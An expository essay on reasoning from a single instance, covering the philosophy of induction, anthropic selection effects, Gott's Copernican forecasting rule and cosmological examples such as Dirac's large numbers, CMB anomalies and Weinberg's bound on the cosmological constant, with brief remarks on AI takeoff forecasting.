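# Reasoning from a single instance: how sciences do it and what AI forecasting can borrow

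## What one case can and cannot show

Single-case inference means drawing a general conclusion from the only known instance of a kind. Several sciences depend on it. Cosmologists can observe only one universe. Biologists know of one origin of life and one species that builds radio telescopes, and linguists have only the human example of language. People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) are in much the same position when they look for precedents, because they have one evolved technological species and a handful of major breaks in economic history. The older sciences have worked with this kind of evidence for longer and have corrected some of the mistakes they made with it.

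In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough to support a general conclusion when thousands are sometimes too few. Whoever can answer that, he wrote, "knows more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients". When a chemist announces a new substance and describes its properties, everyone accepts that they hold wherever the substance is found, even if the chemist examined only one specimen. Anyone who hesitates is wondering whether the chemist did the experiment properly. Yet all the black crows on record would not outweigh the word of one trustworthy witness who had caught a grey one.

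Mill partly explained why some generalisations are more reliable than others. Europeans were wrong to believe that all swans were white but right to reject Pliny's report of men whose heads grew beneath their shoulders, although their direct evidence was about equally good in both cases. Experience with other animals gave them stronger grounds for the second belief, because animals vary a good deal in colour but very little in the arrangement of their main organs.

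### Why one sample of bismuth is enough

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2003) compares two inferences. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. Both have the same form, but chemistry books print an element's melting point on the strength of a few samples, while nobody would trust the inference about wax. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, whereas bismuth is an element, and chemists know that samples of an element generally have similar physical properties. Norton argues that this knowledge justifies the generalisation and that the pattern "some, therefore all" contributes nothing. He summarises this view as "All induction is local". Even the knowledge about elements has exceptions, since sulphur comes in several solid forms with different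 melting points.

Marie Curie's work on radium shows that a general claim can rest on very little material. Curie processed several tons of uranium ore residue, and carried out several thousand crystallisations, to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride. From that sample Curie reported the crystal form of radium chloride in general, and within ten years Ernest Rutherford repeated it as established fact. Norton (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated*, stresses how selective such an inference has to be. A particular grain of table salt may be a perfect cube, but no chemist would conclude that every grain is. The property that all the grains share is membership of the "cubic system", a family of shapes built on three equal, perpendicular axes, and crystallographers needed generations to find that description. Biologists have no comparable description for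 life, so from Earth alone they cannot tell whether the use of DNA is true of life elsewhere, like belonging to the cubic system, or an accident of the specimen, like being a perfect cube.

Chemists knew that elements were uniform because they had handled dozens of them, but a science of a single case, such as cosmology, has no other cases to compare. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton (2025) allows investigators to begin by assuming the uniformity they need, but they must later find independent support for the assumption or give up the conclusion. Ptolemy's followers calculated the distances of the planets by assuming that the heavenly spheres were packed as closely as possible, but that assumption never gained independent support. Copernicus also derived distances, by assuming that the Earth circles the Sun, and his assumption was later supported, chiefly by Newton's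 mechanics.

Some of Norton's critics do not dispute his central claim. McCaskey, in *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, accepts that trying to make induction formal has caused a great deal of trouble, but complains that Norton overlooks a long line of predecessors, including Aristotle, Francis Bacon and William Whewell. A more practical limitation is that a list of relevant facts is not enough to determine how much to revise a belief. Most scientists use probability for that, which Norton regards as one more tool that works only where the facts of the case permit it.

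### How far one observation moves the odds

The prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before considering the evidence in question. The likelihood is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the likelihoods of the same evidence under two hypotheses, and it measures how strongly the evidence favours one over the other. The rule for combining them is a multiplication:

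odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

Suppose a drawer holds ten grey lumps of metal, nine of lead and one of bismuth, and a chemist takes one out at random. The prior odds on bismuth are 1 to 9. Lead melts at about 327 °C, so the chemist puts the lump on a hotplate set to 300 °C. The hotplate is old and erratic. It melts a lump of bismuth 95 times in 100 and, by overheating, a lump of lead 5 times in 100. The lump melts. The Bayes factor is 95 divided by 5, or 19. Multiplying the prior odds by 19 gives odds of 19 to 9, so the probability of bismuth rises from 10% to about 68%. A single observation could change the probability this much because the chemist expected very different results from the two metals, and knew what to expect only because other people had melted lead and bismuth before.

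A black swan has a likelihood of zero if all swans are white, so a single sighting refutes that hypothesis. A white swan is much weaker evidence. Its likelihood is 1 if all swans are white and 0.99 if 99 in 100 are, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.01. A thousand white swans would still build up to a factor of about 23,000 if each were an independent draw from all the swans in the world. But the black swans lived in Australia, so Europeans were going to see white swans whichever hypothesis was true. The Bayes factor of each European sighting was therefore about 1, and a million sightings were no more informative than one.

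### Evidence that comes with the observer

Europeans misjudged swans because of where they lived. An observation selection effect is a more fundamental bias, which arises because evidence can reach observers only where there are observers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a well-known example in *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that life must arise very readily, since "as soon as conditions permit, up it pops". But suppose that intelligent life needs an accident so improbable that it happens on one planet in a trillion. The inhabitants of that planet will find intelligent life on it, just as they would if every planet had some. The likelihood of the observation is 1 either way, so the Bayes factor is 1. The physicist Robert Dicke had used a similar effect decades earlier to explain a numerical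 coincidence involving the age of the universe.

Our existence counts against theories that imply there would probably be no inhabited planets anywhere. Few theories imply this if the universe is large enough.

An appeal to selection can also fail by its own standards. Ludwig Boltzmann suggested in 1895 that the universe as a whole is in disorder, and that we see an orderly part because life can exist only in the rare regions where chance has produced some order. The standard objection is that observers could live in a much smaller orderly region than ours, and that chance produces small regions far more often than large ones. If Boltzmann were right, nearly all observers would live in small pockets of order, and we do not. Bostrom points out that this objection relies on the unstated premise that we may regard ourselves as typical of observers in general. Without that premise, our observations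 don't count against Boltzmann's theory, because it does allow for a few observers who see what we see.

### Two rules for observers

Philosophers have made that premise precise in more than one way, and the versions conflict. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) introduces the two leading rules with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people and puts them in separate rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people and puts them in separate rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or talk to anyone else. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. What is the probability that the coin landed heads?

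Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your reference class. A reference class is the set of cases of which you treat the known one as a member or a sample, and here we assume it is everyone God creates. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally probable. Learning that your room is one of the first ten favours heads by a Bayes factor of 100, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only ten people in a thousand are if it landed tails. The probability of heads therefore rises to 100/101.

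The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds a step at the beginning, in which you take your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Tails would produce a hundred times as many people who might be you, so before you learn your room number, SIA makes tails a hundred times as probable as heads. The room number then favours heads by the same factor of 100 as before, and the two factors cancel. This is to be expected, because ten people occupy those rooms however the coin falls.

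| Rule | Probability of heads before you know your room | Probability of heads once you know it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 (about 99%) |
| SIA | 1/101 (about 1%) | 1/2 |

The choice between SSA and SIA greatly affects what we can infer from real evidence. Under SSA, with intelligent observers as the reference class, the fact that our planet produced intelligence is no evidence of how often planets do so. But features that observers could exist without can be evidence of how common those features are. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats use to navigate. Suppose two hypotheses, equally probable at first, are that echolocation occurs on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as probable as the first. Under SIA, our existence alone is strong evidence that the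 universe has many inhabited planets.

Both rules have problems that their critics consider fatal. SSA depends on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. If yours contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, learning your room number leaves the probability of heads at one half. SSA also supports the doomsday argument, which uses birth order instead of room numbers. Finding yourself among the first hundred billion or so humans favours a small total, and so an early end for humanity, much as a low room number favours heads. SIA does not depend on the reference class, and it cancels the doomsday argument. But under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny prior to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it.

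The dispute is still open. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) offers a third approach, in which people take account of everything they perceive and remember but describe it without words such as "I" and "now". A later defence of SIA, *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that anyone who holds a rival view must accept the doomsday argument, along with stranger conclusions. Shulman and Bostrom work through their problem under both leading rules, which seems sensible until the dispute is settled.

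### Gott's rule and the Berlin Wall

The typicality assumption, that the known case is an ordinary member of its reference class, can also be used in less exotic settings. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned it into a quick forecasting method that anyone can use.

In 1969 Gott visited the Berlin Wall on holiday, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that there was nothing special about the date of the visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If the visit came at the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life was over and three quarters remained, so the Wall would last another 24 years, three times its age. If the visit came at the end, three quarters were over and a quarter remained, so the Wall would last another 2⅔ years, a third of its age. Gott told a friend that there was an even chance the Wall would last between 2⅔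 and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

Gott published the general method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). For a thing of known age, the probability that its remaining lifetime will be at least Y times its current age is 1/(1 + Y). At the 95% level, its remaining lifetime should be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. If *Homo sapiens* is 200,000 years old, that range is about 5,100 to 7.8 million years.

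The physicist Carlton Caves thought Gott's formula could not be a universal rule, and tried it on cases with known answers. By the formula, a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday has an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) argues that Gott misused the Wall's age. A visitor who had no idea when the Wall went up could fairly say that it was equally likely to be in any quarter of its life, but could not convert that into a number of years. Gott could, because he knew the Wall went up in 1961, but that knowledge placed his visit at year eight, so he could no longer treat it as a random point in the Wall's life. According to Caves, a forecaster can legitimately use the age only to update a prior over total lifespans, which is based on what is known about similar things. The forecaster rules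 out every lifespan shorter than the age already reached and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

Caves's algebra shows why the random timing of the visit adds no further evidence about how long a thing will last. If it lasts T years in all, the chance that a random moment of its life falls in year eight is proportional to 1/T, which counts against long lifespans. But the chance that a random visitor finds it still standing is proportional to T, which counts in their favour. The two effects cancel, much as the two factors of 100 did under SIA. Gott's formula follows only if the prior probability density of lasting T years falls off as 1/T², a prior that describes a thing with no characteristic lifespan.

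In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in one university department and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour, so under the rule Gott's expected profit on the six bets was $3,000. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six dogs had died.

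Gott later checked the 95% rule against the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, and with one case left to decide it had held for 94.55% of them. This result supports Gott but does not answer the objection. Caves never denied that in any large collection picked without regard to age, about half the members will be in the first half of their lives. But it does not follow that an old dog has an even chance of doubling its age. Once we know the dog's age, the relevant reference class is old dogs, and people know a good deal about how long those live.

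Caves accepts only one use of Gott's rule, which is for things with no identifiable time scale. The universe or a technological species may seem to fit that description, and for a truly unique thing the rule may be the best anyone can do. But its predictions are very imprecise, since the upper end of the 95% range is 1,521 times the lower end.

### Four questions to put to a single case

The Berlin Wall example can also help separate four questions that people often confuse: whether something is possible, how probable it is, how fast it happens, and by what mechanism.

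The opening of the Berlin Wall proved that a heavily guarded border through the middle of a city can open without a war. One case is enough to prove this, even if it was lucky or atypical, because whatever has happened is possible. But the conclusion covers only circumstances like the original ones, and extending it requires an argument that the new circumstances are similar in the relevant ways. The evolutionary argument for AI, which reasons from the existence of human intelligence to the feasibility of machine intelligence, starts from the same kind of proof, but it also depends on showing that the conclusion extends from biology to engineering.

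The probability of such an outcome is much harder to estimate. A single success could mean that success was almost certain or that we were lucky. To estimate the probability, a forecaster needs either background knowledge of the kind chemists have about elements or a defensible reference class. If observers exist only because the outcome occurred, the forecaster also has to take a position on SSA and SIA.

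The Berlin Wall fell 28 years after it was built, which shows that such a collapse can happen in 28 years, but not that 28 years is usual. Selection can also make a figure from a single case misleading. If a process normally takes longer than a planet stays habitable, observers who depend on it will exist only where it happened to run fast, so the duration they find in their own history will be closer to the fastest case than to the average.

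A single case is usually most useful for studying mechanism, because one case can contain many observations. Historians of the Wall have archives, witnesses and a sequence of decisions to work from, and they can compare each link in the story with what they know of other governments and other crowds. Anyone following East German politics in the autumn of 1989 had far better grounds for a forecast than the Wall's age. Caves argues more generally that watching a thing as it develops normally works better than refining a prior about it. An account of causes can also be applied to a new case by checking whether the same causes are present. But a plausible story about a single sequence of events is easy to write afterwards, and nobody can rerun the events to test it.

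Debates about how fast AI will advance are mostly about AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Forecasters describe a takeoff by how long it lasts and whether it is continuous, meaning that capabilities rise without a jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate.

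## One universe: number coincidences, the microwave sky and the cosmological constant

Cosmologists have only one universe to study, but they can take very many measurements inside it, and some of their conclusions have been precise enough for others to check. Paul Dirac's argument that gravity is weakening is a useful first example because physicists now know what was wrong with it.

### Dirac's large numbers

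In 1937 Dirac compared two seemingly unrelated ratios. The force ratio is the electric attraction between a proton and an electron divided by their gravitational attraction, about 2 × 10³⁹. The age ratio is the age of the universe divided by the time light takes to cross the classical radius of an electron, about 10⁻²³ seconds. Dirac put this ratio at around 10³⁹ too. Modern estimates of the universe's age raise it to about 5 × 10⁴⁰, but a factor of 20 is small next to numbers of this size. The historian Helge Kragh, in *Gravitation and the earth sciences* (2015), lists a third number that Dirac used, the mass of the observable universe divided by the mass of a proton. It is about 10⁷⁸, the square of 10³⁹.

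Dirac did not believe that such numbers could agree by accident, and concluded that some simple law must connect them. Such a law would have to hold at all times, but the age ratio grows as the universe gets older, and the force ratio can grow with it only if gravity weakens. Dirac therefore proposed that G, the constant that sets the strength of gravity, falls in inverse proportion to the age of the universe. The same reasoning implied that the number of protons must grow as the square of the age. The cosmologist James Peebles notes in *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) that Dirac was unclear about where the new particles would come from, and Dirac dropped that part of the idea within a year.

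Robert Dicke answered the argument in 1961. Physicists contain carbon and other elements that form inside stars, so they could not have calculated the age ratio until some stars had lived and died, and they are unlikely to calculate it long after the stars have burnt out. They should therefore expect to find a universe about as old as a long-lived star. The theory of stars links that lifetime to the force ratio, because the weaker gravity is, the more matter it takes to make a star and the longer the star lasts. In Dirac's atomic units, that lifetime roughly equals the force ratio, so observers will find the age ratio close to the force ratio even if gravity never changes.

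Dirac thought that the match was nearly certain if gravity weakened over time and very improbable if it did not. Dicke showed that we should expect the match in both cases, so the Bayes factor is about 1. Observers can exist only during a limited period in the history of the universe, whereas Dirac had assumed that the present is an ordinary moment in that history. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) concludes more generally that a numerical coincidence may come entirely from the history of the universe and need not point to an unknown law.

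Dicke had removed the evidence for weakening gravity, but he had not shown that gravity is constant. He took seriously the possibility that its strength varies, and helped to develop a theory in which it can. *Cuscuta-Galileon cosmology* (2022) estimates that if G changed in step with the expansion of the universe, it would now be changing by about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ of its value each year. Astronomers can look for this by timing laser pulses to reflectors on the Moon and back, since weakening gravity would steadily widen the Moon's orbit. *Solar System Experiments in the Search for Dark Energy and Dark Matter* (2025) reports a fractional change of (−5.0 ± 9.6) × 10⁻¹⁵ per year from such measurements, which is consistent with no change. The margin of error is about 7,000 times smaller than the change that Dirac's hypothesis requires. According to *NovaMoon* (2026), studies of planetary orbits give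 limits about four to ten times looser, mainly because nobody knows exactly how much mass the Sun is losing. Those limits would still exclude Dirac's figure.

### How much one sky can show

Dicke's reply depended on when observers can exist. Observers are also limited in what they can learn because they can see so little of the universe, and cosmologists can calculate this limit exactly.

The cosmic microwave background is light that has been travelling since the universe was about 380,000 years old. Its temperature is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and varies by only about one part in 100,000 across the sky. The standard model of cosmology, which combines ordinary matter with cold dark matter and a constant dark energy, treats our sky as one outcome of a random process. It predicts the average strength of the variations at each angular size, but not where the warm and cool patches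 will fall. That average is taken over all the skies the process could have produced, of which we can observe only one.

Cosmologists label each angular size with a whole number l, the multipole. Patches at multipole l are about 180/l degrees across, so l = 2, the quadrupole, describes variations that span the whole sky, and l = 1,000 describes patches about a fifth of a degree across. It takes 2l + 1 independent numbers to describe the pattern at multipole l. According to the standard model, each of them is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and the theory predicts the variance of that curve. To test the prediction, cosmologists square the 2l + 1 measured numbers and take the average. The square of a single draw has a standard deviation √2 times the variance being estimated, and averaging 2l + 1 squares divides this by √(2l + 1). The relative uncertainty of the estimate is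 therefore

√(2/(2l + 1))

The quadrupole has five numbers, so its uncertainty is √(2/5), or 63%. The multipole l = 1,000 has 2,001 numbers, so its uncertainty is √(2/2,001), or 3.2%. Averaging over a hundred neighbouring multipoles reduces that to about 0.3%.

This uncertainty is called cosmic variance. A perfect telescope would not reduce it, because it comes from the limited number of patches in the sky, not from measurement error. For the largest patches, the measurements are already about as good as they can be. *Planck 2018 results. I. Overview and the cosmological legacy of Planck* (2018) points out that measuring them again therefore cannot make an odd result more or less significant. The formula also shows that one universe can provide more than one independent draw. It provides five for the quadrupole and thousands for small patches.

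### Patterns found after the fact

The quadrupole is weaker than the standard model predicts. *The low level of correlation observed in the CMB sky* (2017) gives an expected variance of about 1,100 (in millionths of a degree, squared) and a measured one of about 172. The measured value is 84% too low, but the uncertainty is 63%, so the shortfall is less serious than it looks. If the whole sky could be used, a quadrupole this weak would appear in about 2% of random skies. The paper uses 100,000 simulated skies, with the Milky Way masked out as it is in real maps, and concludes that the low value is "by itself not exceedingly anomalous".

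Even 2% makes the low quadrupole seem more surprising than it is. Nobody had predicted a low quadrupole in particular, and people would have been just as interested in a low value at l = 3 or l = 7. If each of the 20 lowest multipoles has a 2% chance of being this weak, the chance that at least one is this weak is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

The first maps from WMAP, a NASA satellite, showed a stranger pattern. The quadrupole and the next multipole, the octopole, each have a preferred axis, and in the standard model the two axes should be unrelated. In *The significance of the largest scale CMB fluctuations in WMAP*, Angélica de Oliveira-Costa and colleagues found them only about 10 degrees apart. Two random axes would lie that close 1 time in 62. Kate Land and João Magueijo then found that the alignment continued up to l = 5, and it became known as the "axis of evil". Their later paper, *The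 Axis of Evil revisited*, says that everyone agrees the feature is in the data but that its extent is still disputed.

People calculated the pattern's probability only after noticing it, which is a problem. *Seven-Year Wilkinson Microwave Anisotropy Probe (WMAP) Observations* (2010) gives a humorous example: a member of the WMAP team had spotted Stephen Hawking's initials, "SH", in the temperature map. The probability of those two letters appearing at that place and angle is tiny, much lower than that of several anomalies that cosmologists have taken seriously. But nobody had decided beforehand to look for letters, or for Hawking's initials. A map this rich contains so many possible patterns that some very improbable ones are bound to appear.

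Planck, a European satellite with more sensitive instruments than WMAP, detected the same large-scale anomalies, so faults in WMAP's equipment cannot explain them. In *Planck 2018 results. VII. Isotropy and Statistics of the CMB*, Akrami, Ashdown and colleagues (2019) call chance the conservative explanation, given that the anomalies are only modestly significant and people were free to choose what to test. They add that further study of the temperature map cannot settle the matter.

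Later work has weakened some of the anomalies but not the alignment. Earlier studies had masked as much as 26% of the sky to keep out light from our own galaxy. Herold and Addison (2025), in *Nearly Full-Sky Low-Multipole Cosmic Microwave Background Temperature Anisotropy*, cleaned the maps well enough to mask only 1%. Two of the five anomalies they studied fell from about 3 sigma to about 2, while the alignment of the quadrupole and octopole stayed near 3. Chance alone produces a 2-sigma result about once in 22 tries and a 3-sigma result about once in 370.

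*Strong Evidence Against a Statistically Isotropic Universe* (2023) disputes that chance is enough to explain the anomalies. It takes four of them together and puts the probability of all four occurring in the standard model at 3 in 100 million or less. Considering them together is a fair response to critics who have dismissed them one at a time. But the four were chosen because they were already known to be odd. A list of 50 statistics contains 230,300 possible sets of four, so the probability of finding a set this extreme could be as high as 0.7%. Nobody knows how long the real list is, so the correction can't be exact. It seems reasonable to regard the anomalies as unexplained, but not as a refutation of the standard model.

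The better remedy is to fix the hypothesis now and test it on other data. The microwave background is also polarised, and most of the polarisation comes from different fluctuations in the early universe, so it is a partly independent sample. Akrami and colleagues found no clear counterpart of the temperature anomalies in Planck's polarisation maps, although noise and leftover instrumental effects limited the test. *LiteBIRD Science Goals and Forecasts. E-mode Anomalies* (2025) works out how a planned satellite could repeat the test with cleaner data.

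### Weinberg's limit on the cosmological constant

Steven Weinberg made his argument about the cosmological constant before it was measured, which gave the argument a great advantage over the axis of evil. The constant represents an energy that empty space has everywhere and at all times. If it is positive, it speeds up the expansion of the universe. Crude estimates from particle physics make it some 120 orders of magnitude larger than the largest value astronomers could have missed, and in the 1980s many physicists expected that an undiscovered principle would make it exactly zero.

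In 1987 Weinberg considered that the constant might take different values in different "subuniverses", perhaps separate regions of one very large universe. Matter thins out as space expands, but the energy density of empty space does not change, so a large constant soon dominates. If that happens before gravity has gathered matter into galaxies, no galaxies, stars or planets form, and there are no astronomers. The energy density of empty space in any subuniverse with astronomers should therefore be no greater than the density of matter was when galaxies began to form. Astronomers have seen galaxies from a time when distances in the universe were a fifth of what they are now, and matter was then 5³, or 125, times as dense. In 1998 two teams observing exploding stars discovered that the expansion is accelerating, and the energy density they inferred for empty space was only about 2.3 times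 the present density of matter.

The physicist Lee Smolin, in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, accepts this limit but denies that it supports the idea of many universes. The limit follows from the fact that our universe contains galaxies, and it doesn't depend on observers or on other universes. If the constant had been far too large for galaxies to form, physicists would have had to look for a mistake in their account of how galaxies form.

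A limit also leaves open what value to expect below it. To get a prediction, Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, calculated what a randomly chosen astronomer in any of the subuniverses would measure:

probability of observing a value ∝ prior probability of the value × number of observers who measure it

For the prior, they assumed that all values in the relevant range are equally probable. The range that permits galaxies is extremely narrow by the standards of particle physics, and almost any smooth distribution is nearly flat over a small enough range. A distribution could still have some unusual feature at zero, but they saw no reason to expect one. They compared this with the temperature of Antarctic ice, where there is no reason to expect anything unusual at zero degrees Fahrenheit.

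They could not count observers, so they used the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies instead. In their model, a patch of the early universe collapses only if its density exceeds the average by a certain amount. That threshold grows with the cube root of the energy of empty space, so an eightfold increase in the energy doubles it. Larger values of the energy leave less matter in galaxies and therefore fewer observers. Very small values are rare because they make up little of the range.

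The values that astronomers then favoured were somewhat below the middle of the predicted distribution, but overlapped its 5th to 95th percentile range. *Living in the Multiverse* (Weinberg, 2005) reports that the original calculation gave a 12% probability of a constant as small as the one since discovered. With better data on the early universe, that probability rose to 15.6%. The median observer would measure a vacuum energy density 13.3 times that of matter, nearly six times the ratio we find.

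Those figures are sensitive to how large a collapsing patch of matter must be to keep the heavy elements from its first stars, which it needs to form planets. The 15.6% is based on patches that would now have a radius of 2 megaparsecs, about 6.5 million light years. With a radius of 1 megaparsec, it falls to 7.2%.

The prediction could have failed. Weinberg (2000), in *The Cosmological Constant Problems*, recalls that early galaxy counts pointed to a constant too small for this kind of explanation. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg said beforehand that they would have to abandon the explanation if the true value was more than two orders of magnitude below the average. According to Weinberg, the editor of the *Astrophysical Journal* disliked such arguments, and the three had to present their paper as a possible argument against this kind of explanation.

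It is hard to judge how much the successful prediction supported the idea of many subuniverses. A likelihood of 12% or 15.6% is respectable, but there is little to compare it with. The simplest alternative, that the constant is exactly zero, does not fit the observations, and no other theory has given a definite value. Martel and colleagues wrote that astronomy alone cannot confirm that other subuniverses exist, since we observe only one.

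The calculation also assumed that only the cosmological constant varies between subuniverses. Sean Carroll objects in *Is Our Universe Natural?* that the answer can change dramatically if the strength of the early density variations differs too. Because of the cube root in the collapse condition, variations ten times as strong would let galaxies form with a constant a thousand times as large. Weinberg replies, crediting Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin, that the theory still predicts the constant divided by the cube of the strength of the variations. This prediction is less ambitious, because it no longer explains why the constant itself is so small.

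### What to count

In *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Lambda* (2006), Starkman and Trotta kept the flat prior but weighted each universe in proportion to the largest number of observations that anyone in it could ever make. A value of the cosmological constant that permits more observations will be measured more often.

An observation uses energy, and in a universe with a smaller cosmological constant an observer can eventually collect energy from a larger region. Such a universe also cools to a lower final temperature, at which each observation needs less energy. The number of possible observations therefore rises as the constant shrinks, and is inversely proportional to the constant when the constant is small. Weighting universes by this number gives a probability of about 1 in 100,000 for a constant at least as large as ours. The probability rises to about 5 in 10,000 if intelligent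 life appears at a tenth of the universe's present age, and falls to 4 in a trillion if it takes ten times the present age. Our constant is thus far larger than expected under this weighting, although it is a little smaller than expected under the galaxy count.

Part of the contrast comes from a further assumption about the smallest value the constant can take. Weighting values in inverse proportion to their size gives every factor of ten the same total weight, down towards zero, so the sum is infinite unless there is a minimum. Starkman and Trotta took theirs from an estimate that string theory, a proposed theory of all the forces, allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ kinds of universe. This spreads the probability over 377 factors of ten below our value. A higher minimum would make our value less improbable.

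This does not answer their main objection. They claimed only that their count was no worse than the usual one, and neither physics nor probability theory determines which to use. Counts that stay closer to the original idea can also give different answers. *Do anthropic arguments really work?* (2022), which examines how the constant affects star formation over the whole history of a universe, finds that the production of observers peaks when the constant is 400 to 500 times the value we measure. This is the reference class problem again, since even an exact calculation can give an answer that depends mainly on the choice of what to count.

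### Whether to assume that we are typical

All of these counts treat us as a random draw from something. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, reject that assumption. They imagine a theory which implies that intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of Jupiter and greatly outnumber humans. It would be absurd, they say, to reject the theory without looking at Jupiter, just because it makes humans untypical of the solar system. But anyone who treats being human as the result of a random draw must reject it, because with H humans and J jovians the chance of drawing a human is H/(H + J), which is small if J is large.

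Hartle and Srednicki call this the selection fallacy. We were not chosen at random from among humans and jovians, and we have no data on how many jovians there are. We know roughly how many humans there are, and both theories account for that equally well. Someone who prefers theories that make us typical can give them a higher prior, but should say that this is a preference. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives the same result for Jupiter, because its two effects cancel here as they did in God's Coin Toss.

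The consequences are more serious for cosmology, as Hartle and Srednicki show with a model universe that goes through a series of cycles. Each cycle is either red or blue, and each has the same chance of containing observers. Suppose there are 100 cycles, all red on one theory and only ten red on another. We observe that our cycle is red. Someone who reasons as a random observer will say this favours the all-red theory by a factor of 10, since every observer sees red on that theory and only about a tenth do on the other.

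Hartle and Srednicki would describe the evidence as "at least one cycle has observers and is red". If p is the chance that a cycle has observers, and a theory has n red cycles, the likelihood is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When observers are very rare, with p = 1/10,000, the two theories' likelihoods are about 0.01 and 0.001, and the Bayes factor is again 10. But if half of all cycles have observers, the likelihoods are almost 1 and 0.999, so seeing red is almost no evidence for one theory over the other.

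Many modern theories imply a universe so large that nearly every possible observation happens somewhere. Under Hartle and Srednicki's rule, anything we see supports two such theories equally. Weinberg's prediction would then not test the multiverse, whether it succeeded or failed. A multiverse that includes subuniverses like ours would give the measured constant a likelihood of 1, but it would have given the same likelihood to a constant a thousand times smaller.

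Their critics find this unacceptable. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) argues that everyone who interprets an experiment assumes they are a typical observer, and that science could not rule out theories without this assumption. *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science* uses the temperature of the microwave background as an example. Cosmologists reject a value of 3.1 degrees because they measure 2.7. But in a large enough universe at 3.1 degrees, a few observers would still measure 2.7 because of freak local conditions or faulty senses. The measurement counts against 3.1 only if we are unlikely to be among them. The physicist Don Page, in *Typicality Defended* (2007), agrees with Hartle and Srednicki that a theory is not wrong merely because it makes us untypical. But he argues that a theory's likelihoods for all possible observations should add up to 1, and that theories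 that make us typical then do better without any special prior.

The critics seem right that cosmologists need some rule of this kind when a theory implies that every observation occurs somewhere. But Hartle and Srednicki have a strong case against assuming that we are typical of whatever class comes to mind, and the disagreement over whether to count galaxies or observations shows how badly that assumption can mislead. Feraz Azhar reaches a similar position in *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016). We do not know enough about our situation to assume that we are typical, but the question affects predictions too much to ignore.

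### If dark energy is changing

Weinberg's argument was about a constant, but the energy that drives the acceleration may not be constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic distance in how galaxies cluster, which astronomers use as a ruler. DESI's 2025 results came from nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars.

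*Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) summarises the DESI team's comparison of a cosmological constant with dark energy that changes over time. Combined with data on the microwave background, the DESI measurements favoured changing dark energy at 3.1 sigma. Adding data on exploding stars gave 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2 sigma, depending on which of three catalogues the team used.

The evidence moved in both directions during 2026. In August, Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reported that a newer result had shifted part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. In September, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reported that a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars again pointed to change. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported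 that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, do not quite fit the standard model either. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, said she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

*Beyond j=1* (2026) warns that several results of 3 or 4 sigma are not independent, because the surveys observe the same universe and many of the analyses share data. If the results were independent, together they would be overwhelming. The Dark Energy Survey's test, *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), leaves out about 1,000 square degrees of sky when it adds DESI's measurements of the sound-wave distance, because both projects mapped that area and combining them would count it twice.

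If dark energy turns out to be changing, Weinberg's limit will be largely unaffected, because galaxies form only if dark energy is weak enough while they are forming, whatever it does later. The prediction would need more revision. Weinberg showed in 2000 that a field that changes slowly enough can replace the constant in the argument, with the prior now applied to the field's starting value. But someone would have to justify a flat prior for that value, and the need for galaxies would not explain why the field has begun to fade now. A theory that did explain this might also predict the strength of dark energy, and physicists could then compare its likelihood with the roughly 12% that Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg obtained.

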